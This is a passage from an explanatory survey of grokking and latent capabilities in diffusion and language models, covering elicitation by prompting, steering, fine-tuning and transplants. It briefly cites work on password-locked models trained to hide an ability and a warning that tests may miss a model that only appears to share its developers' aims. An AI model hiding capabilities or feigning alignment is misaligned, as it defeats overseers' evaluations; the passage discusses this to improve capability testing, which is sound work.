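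Park and colleagues trained the model on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue circles, which it had never seen. A model that has learned to vary colour and size independently should be able to combine small with blue. A separate classifier, which made no mistakes on its own test pictures, judged the colour and size of each circle the model drew.

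To follow the model's progress, they plotted these judgements in a *concept space*, which has one axis for each property. With colour on the horizontal axis and size on the vertical, large red circles are at the bottom left, large blue at the bottom right, small red at the top left and small blue at the top right. As training continues, the model's answers to the request for small blue circles trace a path across this square.

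The shape of the path depends on the *concept signal*, which measures how much a picture changes when one property changes:

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|,

where z is the list of properties and G is the process that turns them into a picture. A stronger contrast between red and blue gives colour a stronger signal, because getting the colour wrong then causes larger errors in the pixels. Park and colleagues varied the contrast and the difference in size, and counted the steps until the model drew small blue circles with 80% accuracy. The stronger a property's signal, the sooner the model learned it.

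When size had the stronger signal, the model at first produced small red circles when asked for small blue ones. Its path headed for the top left corner, then turned sharply towards the top right. When colour had the stronger signal, the path headed for large blue circles first. In this early stage, which Park and colleagues call "concept memorisation", the model treats an unfamiliar request like a familiar one that shares the property with the stronger signal, rather than simply storing pictures.

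They reproduced these paths with a simple formula for the point that the model is heading towards at time t:

d(t) = z̃ + (ẑ − z̃) / (1 + e^(−(t − t̂))).

Here z̃ is the familiar class, ẑ is the right one and t̂ is the time of the switch. The formula assumes that the switch happens, so it describes the turn without explaining it. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) goes further by analysing the training of a simple two-layer network. In that network, the loss on unseen combinations can fall more than once early in training, with a rise in between. The predicted behaviour also appeared in diffusion models.

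### Three ways of asking

Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already combine colour and size at the turn, although it still drew the wrong circles. They tested this in three ways, using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

The *ordinary prompt* gave the usual numbers for a small blue circle. The blue in this dataset was muted, with red, green and blue values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6.

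The *exaggerated prompt* asked for a stronger blue. Park and colleagues tried five settings, from the usual one up to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95, and reported the best score.

The third method changed the *internal state*. A part of the network called the embedding module turns the prompt into a list of numbers h, which guides the rest of the network. Park and colleagues replaced h with

h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large,

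where h_blue and h_large are the parts of h that point in the directions for "blue" and "large". They found the blue direction by passing a strongly blue prompt through the embedding module, and the other in a similar way. They tried four values each for α and β.

With the ordinary prompt, some of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never succeeded. With the exaggerated prompt or the changed internal state, the model drew small blue circles consistently from about 6,000 steps. Both methods began to work at about the same time in every run, which was also when the path in concept space turned.

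Park and colleagues concluded that learning has two phases. The network first learns to vary colour and size independently, and later learns to connect the ordinary prompt to that ability. To test this, they transplanted the embedding module from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. In some runs, the earlier network could then follow the ordinary prompt from about the time that the other methods began to work. The part that draws the picture must therefore have been ready, and the early embedding module was preventing the prompt from working. In other runs the transplant did not help. The final module can only help if it has learned to handle the ordinary prompt, and in some runs the model never did.

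Incomplete descriptions in the training data also make the ordinary prompt less reliable. In another experiment, the model learned from red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and had to draw blue triangles. Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from half of the prompts for red triangles, so the training data gave weaker evidence that colour and shape are separate. The exaggerated prompt gave 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, but the ordinary prompt still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. With "red" removed from all of those prompts, the model drew red triangles when asked for blue ones.

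### Faces

Park and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for features such as hats and smiles. They trained a model on men with and without hats and on women without hats, then asked for women with hats. With the ordinary prompt, the model did not learn to draw them within 2 million steps and mostly drew women without hats. When they changed its internal state, its accuracy began to rise at about 500,000 steps.

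The faces are a more realistic case than the circles, and the gap between the two ways of asking is wider. But neither result shows that the ordinary prompt would eventually have worked. When smiles replaced hats, the path in concept space turned in a similar way, but the model still did not reliably draw smiling women after 2 million steps.

### Is this grokking?

Park and colleagues note that the test score rises late here, as it does in grokking, but they give two reasons for treating the cases separately.

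One difference from grokking is that the test cases lie outside the training distribution. In modular addition, the unseen sums are a random sample from the same table as the training sums, whereas here the training set leaves out a whole class of pictures. But some grokking research also tests models outside the training distribution. Wang and colleagues' transformers, for example, learned late in training to compare facts that no training comparison had used.

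The other reason is that the ability appears suddenly even inside the network, whereas Nanda and colleagues found a circuit that formed gradually. The evidence for this is weaker, because Park and colleagues measured suddenness from the pictures that the altered network produced. A mechanism could grow gradually inside the network and still produce the right colour only once it became strong enough. To rule this out, they would need a progress measure for the mechanism itself, comparable to the restricted loss, and they do not have one. Still, the late success of ordinary prompting differs from most of the earlier cases of grokking, because the network could already do the task when the ability was elicited in another way.

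### Could the intervention supply the ability?

One could argue that the network could not yet draw small blue circles at step 6,000, and that Park and colleagues' intervention was partly responsible for the success. Their definition of a capability does not depend on how the model is prompted, so they count success by any of these methods as showing the capability. But we cannot determine from a definition how much of the success came from the network.

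Park and colleagues' best reply is that no method worked before the transition. If adding "blue" and subtracting "large" were enough to produce the picture, it should have worked at earlier checkpoints too. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that amplifies the effect of a prompt, also helped only after the transition. In sparse parity, by contrast, deleting the irrelevant weights gave perfect accuracy before any training.

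This reply depends partly on where the directions came from. If Park and colleagues derived them afresh from each checkpoint, the early failures could be due to poor directions rather than to the rest of the network being unready. The transplants are some evidence against this, because even with the fully trained embedding module, the earlier networks succeeded only from about the same point in training, at least in the runs where the transplant worked.

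The interventions also supplied little information. Choosing the best of five prompts conveys at most 2.3 bits, and choosing the best of 16 combinations of α and β conveys at most 4 bits. The ordinary prompt already specified "blue" and "small", so the changes mainly added emphasis. The experimenters had to know which properties to emphasise and assume that each corresponds to a direction, but a network could not learn how to draw a small blue circle from either of these.

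The failures before the transition are less informative than the successes after it, because an intervention can fail on a network that has the ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Their summary reports that fine-tuning worked best and prompting with examples worked fairly well, but steering the internal state was not effective. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, argues that prompts written by hand can also miss an ability the network has, and proposes finding prompts by gradient descent instead.

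There is good evidence that, from about step 6,000, Park and colleagues' model had an ability that ordinary prompts did not bring out. Before that, it may have had a partial ability or none. All three methods need a mechanism that already works, so they can't be used to distinguish between these two cases.

### Steering with the target in hand

*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) is the closest independent test. While Park and colleagues tested one model at many stages of training, this study varied the training data and tested finished models. Its pictures showed one coloured shape partly behind another, in 54 combinations of shapes and colours, and the prompts were captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square".

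When all combinations were equally common, ordinary prompts worked over 90% of the time. When one property became rarer, accuracy declined slowly until that property appeared in only about 1% of the training pictures, then dropped sharply. Steering the model's internal state kept accuracy higher. In one experiment, no training picture had a square in front, although some had squares at the back. Prompts for a square in front failed, but steering produced the right combination more than half the time.

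The objection that the intervention supplies the ability is stronger here. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed, but they optimised each steering vector on pictures of the combination they wanted, so the vector could have carried information from those pictures that the model lacked. Park and colleagues built theirs without any such pictures.

Their negative results limit how much the vector could have added. When the training captions left out several of the properties, steering towards the full combination succeeded less than 30% of the time, even though the pictures showed those properties and the vector again came from target pictures. Optimisation therefore could not reliably produce every combination. Tests on CelebA gave the same general pattern, including the sharp drop when a feature became rare.

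*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) recovers unseen combinations by another method. The method starts from an example, looks for related groups of pictures in what the model has learned, and combines them to guide generation. On CelebA and on coloured handwritten digits, this gave better results than relying on the example alone or on the nearest familiar class. The researchers take this as evidence that the trained model already encodes unseen combinations, but their method also begins with a picture of the target.

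These studies support Park and colleagues' claim that a diffusion model can sometimes draw more than ordinary prompts bring out. They do not repeat the original experiment's measurements over the course of training, so the claim that the ability appears suddenly still rests mainly on the original work.

### Fine-tuning language models to see what comes next

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied abilities that language models show only at larger scale. On some tasks, models guess at random until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value, the point of emergence, and then begin to improve. The researchers asked whether they could predict this value using only models that still guess at random.

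Researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights on each task. The fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher pretraining loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, so fine-tuning let weaker models do better than chance. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker models began to improve.

They described performance as

performance = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, with E(D) = k (log D)^a + C,

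where L is the pretraining loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E(D) is the point of emergence and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Performance stays at B until L falls below E(D), then rises in a straight line. To predict when emergence would occur with prompting alone, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

They fitted the formula to the smallest models and checked it against the larger ones. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then left out the stronger of the small checkpoints to find out how early the prediction would have worked:

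| Task | Compute needed for emergence, relative to the strongest model used |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These predictions were about models that already existed. Snell and colleagues also estimated that LLaMA 2 would start to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion weights, but had no model of that size to test.

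The prediction can be right whether or not the smaller models had a hidden ability. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may bring out an ability the model already has or teach it one it was close to learning. Snell and colleagues do not settle which it did. The steady effect of more data suggests that fine-tuning did at least some teaching, since a few examples should be enough to bring out a complete ability.

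Testing checkpoints can also mislead. *EvoLM* (2025) found that a checkpoint taken partway through a long training run performs worse than a model trained to completion on the same amount of text, partly because the checkpoint's learning rate has not yet come down. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning a checkpoint might therefore come from finishing its training. Snell and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing models at equal pretraining loss instead of equal amounts of text.

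Other researchers have used the same approach to track progress. *Amuro and Char* (2024) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of one small language model and found improvements from pretraining that became visible only after fine-tuning. *ZGCM-1* (2026) briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same data. The model's score on a mathematics test after fine-tuning rose from 36% to 74% over the middle stage of training, although the last checkpoint received three passes through the data and the others only two. Such scores show that later checkpoints are better starting points for fine-tuning, but not whether the ability was there before it.

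### How much help is too much?

One way to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it is to limit how much fine-tuning can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits, which is far too few to store answers to a varied test, so the model must have had much of what it needed before fine-tuning.

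*Bits That Count* applies Donoway and colleagues' excess description length to the same problem. It finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and that sometimes a single example is enough. However, part of the early gain may come from learning the expected answer format, which Donoway and colleagues show can produce a quick improvement distinct from acquiring a capability.

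An intervention can also supply a component that the network lacks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Pythia, a family of public language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. On a task that required repeating a sequence of numbers, the probability of the right answer jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Attention patterns determine which parts of the text each head draws on. Copying the patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement.

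Baherwani and colleagues describe this both as eliciting the capability early and as evidence that learning these patterns was the bottleneck. The second description fits better, because a head that copies in this task has to attend to the earlier position that holds the right number, so the transplanted pattern nearly gives the answer. The earlier model could use the pattern but had not learned to produce it, so it had only part of the ability. Howe found a similar order in two Pythia models, where a previous-token head formed one checkpoint before the ability to repeat sequences.

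The timing in Pythia also varied widely with the random starting weights, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. By contrast, Park and colleagues' alternative methods began to work at almost the same step in every run. The two results may be consistent, since success with ordinary prompts also varied between Park and colleagues' runs, but the difference is a reason not to assume that hidden abilities in language models appear on a regular schedule.

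Merely reading an answer from a network's internal state is even weaker evidence of a hidden ability. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the internal states of small transformers could extract the right answers on all eight tasks before the transformers could produce them. It also warns that the classifier can itself learn part of the task.

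## Language models: whether grokking happens in pretraining

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. If grokking happens during pretraining, the model could at any point be in the delay between fitting its training examples of some skill and generalising from them, and an ordinary test of that skill would show only failure.

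### How pretraining differs from the small experiments

Power and colleagues trained their networks on the same few thousand equations over and over, whereas a language model usually goes through its text about once. The model's loss on each passage is therefore computed before it has learned from that passage, so the training loss already measures generalisation. In this respect pretraining is closer to Barak and colleagues' sparse parity experiments, where the networks always trained on new strings and improved late without grokking. The comparison is inexact because web text contains a good deal of repetition.

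A model also learns thousands of skills at once, and progress is usually measured by a single loss averaged over all tokens. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on a particular skill, and that the loss on those tokens suddenly falls from 4.6, the loss from guessing at random among 100 answers, to zero. The average loss falls by less than 0.00005, which is too little to notice. The average can therefore decline smoothly even if thousands of skills each improve suddenly at different times.

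The tests also differ. In the division run, the training and validation equations came from the same table. A language model trains on web pages, and researchers then test it on exam questions or programming problems. It may predict mathematical web pages well but fail to solve mathematical problems simply because solving them is harder.

To find grokking in pretraining, researchers would therefore have to test a single skill on examples the model had trained on and similar ones it had not. The model would have to do well on the first set while failing on the second, then succeed on the second much later. Researchers would also have to rule out that the first set was easier.

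### Delays within groups of training data

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a public language model with 7 billion weights. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints and 10,000 passages of the model's training text from each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry.

They count a passage as memorised from step t* if its loss ℓ meets two conditions at every later checkpoint t:

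ℓ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(t) − ℓ(T)| ≤ δ,

where T is the last checkpoint and ε and δ are small thresholds. The loss must be low and stay close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and then tested it on benchmark questions from the same area.

The model memorised different passages at different times. Its benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after it had memorised a large number of passages, and this number was higher for mathematics and code than for the other areas. The model never memorised most of its training data and then improved on most questions together, so Li and colleagues conclude that this "global" grokking does not occur in pretraining.

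They argue that a "local" form of grokking does happen in pretraining. They grouped passages by when the model memorised them, and questions by when it began to get them consistently right. They then paired groups of passages with groups of questions on similar subjects. In the four mathematical pairs they plot, accuracy on the questions rose sharply after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for passages that the model memorised later.

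The sorting itself can produce such a leap. Suppose a tenth of the questions become permanently correct at each checkpoint, so the model's overall score rises steadily. Each group's score still jumps from 0 to 100%, because every question in it was wrong at the checkpoint before the group's date and right from then on. The loss on each group of passages levels off at a set time for the same reason. Evidence of a real delay would have to come from the pairing of passages with questions, but a similar subject does not show that the passages taught the model to answer the questions.

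"Memorised" also has a weaker meaning here than in the division run. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage can settle before the model has trained on it, because the model can combine what it learned from other passages. They add that earlier research might have counted this as generalisation. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also object that Li and colleagues define grokking by the training loss alone, with no validation set, and that the delay may not come from pretraining alone, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it.

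Li and colleagues' measurements inside the model avoid some of these problems. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The experts chosen for a passage, layer by layer, form its route. The researchers measured the difference between two routes by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For example, a route through experts 3, 1 and 5 is one substitution away from one through 3, 2 and 5.

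Early in pretraining, the model sent nearly all passages through the same sequence of experts. These routes diverged as it memorised individual passages. After the loss on those passages had settled, the routes of related passages became more alike again, especially in the early layers, but grew further apart in the last layer. The choice of experts for each passage also changed more smoothly from one layer to the next.

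Both measures tracked benchmark accuracy closely. Across the four areas, accuracy had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with the distance between routes and 0.92 to 0.99 with smoothness. Training loss tracked accuracy much less closely. Developers could therefore use the routes to monitor progress without running benchmarks. But the correlations include only checkpoints from after the scores had begun to rise, and the rank correlations Li and colleagues report suggest there were only about four to six of these in each area. Any two quantities that change steadily in late training would correlate strongly over so few points.

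The routes are good evidence that the model kept reorganising after the loss on these passages had settled, but weaker evidence that this improved its answers. They show which parts of the model process a passage but not what those parts compute, so unlike Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss, they do not measure how much of a particular ability was present.

### Grammar with and without exposure

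Grammar makes it easier to compare examples of the same skill. In "the keys to the cabinet are lost", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. To get agreement right in general, a speaker has to know how phrases fit inside one another, which linguists call hierarchical structure. Matching each verb to the nearest noun also works for many simpler sentences.

Shikhar Murty and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers can grok hierarchical structure. They did not study pretraining on ordinary text, and Muckatira and colleagues describe their tasks as artificial, though richer than arithmetic and closer to language. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite the study as evidence that performance on examples unlike the training set can keep improving after the ordinary validation score has levelled off. Wang and colleagues saw a similar late improvement when their transformers learned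 to compare isolated facts.

Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

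From each sentence they extracted the shortest phrase that contains the contrast, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". They called a pair exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and unexposed otherwise. The delay is the number of steps between the exposed pairs reaching 80% accuracy and the unexposed pairs reaching it.

BLiMP has 67 sets of pairs. The researchers discarded most of them because the model learned the rule too early or too late, because no short phrase contained the contrast, or because too few pairs were exposed. Six sets remained, and three runs of the model with 60 million weights gave these delays:

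| Grammatical rule | Delay in steps | Runs with a significant delay |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set ("this sketch") | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, first set ("Paula references") | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, second set ("the students perform") | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past forms ("went bad") | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
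| Sentences with "there is soon to be" | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

A delay counts as significant if it is longer than nearly all the delays found when the same pairs are randomly divided 1,000 times into groups of the same sizes. Muckatira and colleagues dropped the set with no delay from their main analysis. If that set is included, five of the six suitable sets show a delay. The exposed pairs also generally came first in the smaller and larger models.

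In most sets, the gap between the log probabilities of the two sentences grew over the same steps as the improvement, so the 80% threshold did not create the improvement. The overall training loss meanwhile fell smoothly and did not show when the model learned each rule.

Muckatira and colleagues point out that these delays are much shorter than in classical grokking. One group of pairs reaches 80% about 10 to 90 million tokens before the other, but the model never fits the exposed pairs perfectly while failing completely on the others.

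Exposure may not be the cause, either. Phrases that occur in web text tend to consist of common words, and a model probably learns that "sketch" is singular sooner than it learns that a rare noun is. Dividing the pairs at random controls for the size of the groups but not for how common their words are. The definition of exposure makes it more plausible that word frequency explains the result. A pair counts as exposed from the start of training even if its phrase first appears at step 1,900, or if only the phrase from the ungrammatical sentence appears. "Student perform" is wrong in "The student perform" but correct in "This will help the student perform", so having seen it would not necessarily help the model choose the right sentence.

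Muckatira and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the exposed pairs. For most of the rules, the direction of this difference became better at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the unexposed pairs as training went on. A few attention heads also came to draw more strongly on the word that determines the grammar, such as "this" when the model reaches "sketch". Different heads did this for different rules.

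For the irregular past forms, the direction separated the sentences well early in training, although the model took hundreds of steps longer to reach 80% accuracy on unexposed pairs than on exposed ones. The model may have had a partial ability during the delay, but the measurements do not establish this, because the researchers did not test whether the direction affected the model's choices.

### Invented tasks in ordinary training text

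Researchers can avoid the problem of familiar words by inventing a task and adding it to the training text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues did this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), using OLMo models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion weights, trained on up to 210 billion tokens.

The researchers picked 100 unrelated tokens and assigned each a number from 0 to 99. In one task, the model had to indicate whether the first of two numbers was smaller than the second. For example, in the sequence "address analyze pony", "pony" meant that the first number was smaller. In the other task, the model had to add the two numbers modulo 100. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, half for training and half for testing. The researchers varied how often the training examples appeared, from about 1,000 per batch of text to one every ten batches.

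Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples. Only larger models grokked modular addition, and only when examples of it were frequent enough. The Fourier waves that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network also appeared in these models, and developed faster with more weights and more frequent examples.

Of these results, this one most resembles classical grokking, and it also came from the most similar conditions. At 1,000 examples per batch, 50,000 batches would contain 50 million examples, so each of the 5,000 training sums would appear about 10,000 times. At the lowest frequency, each would appear about once. The experiment therefore shows that grokking can happen while a model is also learning from ordinary text, but not that ordinary text itself produces grokking.

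Natural text contains some comparable material, such as sums of two ordinary numbers below 100. Huang and colleagues also tracked the models' loss on these sums, to check that their invented tasks had realistic frequencies. Testing whether models grok such sums would require comparing those that occur in the training text with those that do not.

### Why small models keep forgetting

One might suppose that small models fail on rare tasks because they have no room for them. Huang and colleagues propose that common tasks take up the room first, and they analyse a simplified network that learns several linear regression tasks at once. Each task consists of features of different strengths. Learning a feature reduces the total loss by

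u = πλ,

where π is the share of the data that belongs to the task and λ is the feature's strength. A network with room for N features ends up with the N that have the largest u.

For example, suppose that a common task makes up 92% of the data and a rare one 8%, and that the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the common task's features are worth 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, and the rare task's strongest feature is worth 0.08. A network with room for three features learns three from the common task and none from the rare one, however long it trains. With room for four, it also learns the rare task's strongest feature.

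The small network still changes a little each time it trains on a rare example. But it also has features of the common task left to learn, and the updates from that task keep changing the same weights until they undo the change. A larger network has almost completely learned the common task, so the updates from it are weak and the change lasts until the next rare example.

To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a set number of steps and then supplied its examples all at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. With gaps of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned something about the rare task from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to improve with each new batch.

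The language models behaved similarly. When examples of the comparison task arrived in bursts, long gaps between bursts led to higher loss than short ones, even with the same total number of examples. With a burst of 100 examples every 100 batches, larger models retained more.

Huang and colleagues also compared the direction in which ordinary text pushes the neurons most involved in the task with the direction that would improve performance on it. In the model with 1 billion weights, the similarity was close to zero (0.00008 ± 0.02), so ordinary text hardly disturbed what the model had learned. In the model with 20 million weights, it was 0.10 ± 0.09. A positive average by itself would mean that ordinary text helped the task, so the evidence of interference is the large variation between batches, which they attribute to chance collisions.

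On this account, a small model that fails at a rare task has at most a trace of the ability, which is strongest just after training on some examples and does not slowly build up. In the larger models, the features needed for each task were most developed where test accuracy was high. This association does not show whether the features were present well before accuracy rose, as they would have to be if the ability had been hidden.

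Huang and colleagues are more positive about memorisation than most of the grokking literature. If a model retains individual examples for long enough, it can combine them into a general rule, so memorising may be a necessary step towards learning rare tasks. They therefore suggest that something like grokking may happen in practice. Their evidence comes from two artificial tasks, and they do not claim to fully explain why larger models learn more.

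### Is grokking relevant to real training?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) reply that grokking is an "edge case" that developers of leading models need not worry about. They report that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. The effect also tends to weaken as the dataset grows, and the choice of measure can exaggerate it. They cite Miller and colleagues, who induced grokking just by encoding the data in a way that hid the relevant information.

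They also cite Quintin Pope's 2023 assessment of several grokking papers. Pope worried that such simplified tasks would bias the results and keep them from carrying over to more realistic settings. The two-step questions based on Wikipedia illustrate how this could happen, since a transformer grokked them only after researchers added thousands of generated conclusions. Someone who knew only the experiments with invented facts could easily have expected the original questions to be enough.

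The later studies by Muckatira and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues do not refute this position, because neither found the long gap between perfect fitting and generalisation in a natural skill. Muckatira and colleagues found short delays in natural grammar, and Huang and colleagues found grokking in an artificial table.

A small task and a small network are separate limitations. Ootani kept the tasks tiny, with about a hundred possible inputs, and increased the network from 12,000 to 50 million weights. Two of the three regularities tested held at every size. No network did significantly better than the highest accuracy that the training examples made possible, which can be calculated exactly for such small tasks. Grokking also came later when the same symbol stood for different numbers in the first and second positions, and the more these meanings differed, the later it came. The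 third regularity, a relation between weight decay and the share of runs that grokked, did not hold even for the smallest networks when Ootani retrained them from scratch.

Some findings about grokking apply to much larger networks, at least on small tasks. But larger networks don't always generalise sooner. On the easiest of the tasks with two positions, the median time to grokking rose from 700 epochs in the smallest network to 2,300 in the largest. Huang and colleagues' larger models had an advantage that Ootani's did not, because Huang's smaller models had to learn the invented task in competition with everything else in the text.

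Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is still worth studying as a way to test general theories of how networks learn, but they object to explanations that apply only to grokking. One general theory is that a network's features begin to change late in training, and grokking is an extreme case on which to test it. Work on grokking has also produced useful methods, such as Prieto and colleagues' more stable version of the softmax. To make such research more reliable, Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration and more effort to reconcile competing explanations.

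### From grokking to claims about deployed models

Grokking is a change in a network's weights, so a deployed model with fixed weights cannot grok, however long people use it. Havlík (2025) notes in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a trained network with fixed weights in theory always gives the same output for the same input. In practice, outputs can vary because developers add randomness when they generate text and rounding in the hardware can introduce small variations, but neither changes the weights.

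After training stops, a new prompt may still bring out an ability that nobody had noticed, but this ability was unelicited, not acquired through use. Grokking becomes possible again when someone resumes training. Fine-tuning can resemble the original grokking experiments more closely than pretraining does, because it often involves several passes through a small dataset. If developers release a checkpoint from the middle of the delay before generalisation, it keeps whatever masked or partial ability it had at that point.

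Havlík uses grokking, among other evidence, to argue that language models' abilities are genuinely emergent. He thinks they arise from the combined behaviour of many simple parts in a highly sensitive system, and that nobody can in practice predict when an ability will appear. He cites a finding that changing a single initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter the result of training as much as choosing new values for all of them.

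Some aspects of learning are predictable despite this sensitivity. The time a network takes to grok often varies regularly with weight decay, and Howe correctly predicted when small transformers would learn to repeat sequences. Havlík's claim is therefore too strong for small networks, but researchers have not shown that they can make similar predictions for most abilities of large ones.

The concern about concealed abilities arises because behavioural tests have limits. Barez and colleagues warn that safety training and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, may not catch sophisticated failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Grokking suggests that tests could miss something even when no deception is involved.

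The strongest version of the argument starts from the modular addition network, where much of the mechanism that later solved the task was already present while test accuracy was still low. In language models, different skills develop at different times, and the average loss does not show when each one does. Some skills may therefore be partly formed at any checkpoint. Suppose developers test a checkpoint for a dangerous skill, find that it fails, and release its weights. The mechanism for that skill might be nearly complete, and someone else might need only a little more training to finish it. This could happen without a sudden jump across all skills, and without any change in the model while it is in use.

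Each step is possible, but we lack evidence that the last one happens in real pretraining. None of these studies found a natural skill whose mechanism was nearly complete while the model still failed completely at the task. Li and colleagues briefly trained every checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it. Where early checkpoints still failed, this training was not enough to release an ability, though more extensive training on the skill itself might have been. Huang and colleagues' smaller models lost what they had learned about rare tasks instead of accumulating it.

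The argument is a good reason to test individual skills at several checkpoints and again after any further training, but not to assume that a model that fails a test is close to passing it. To know how close it is, developers would need a progress measure for that skill, and researchers have built convincing ones mainly for tasks whose solution they already understood.
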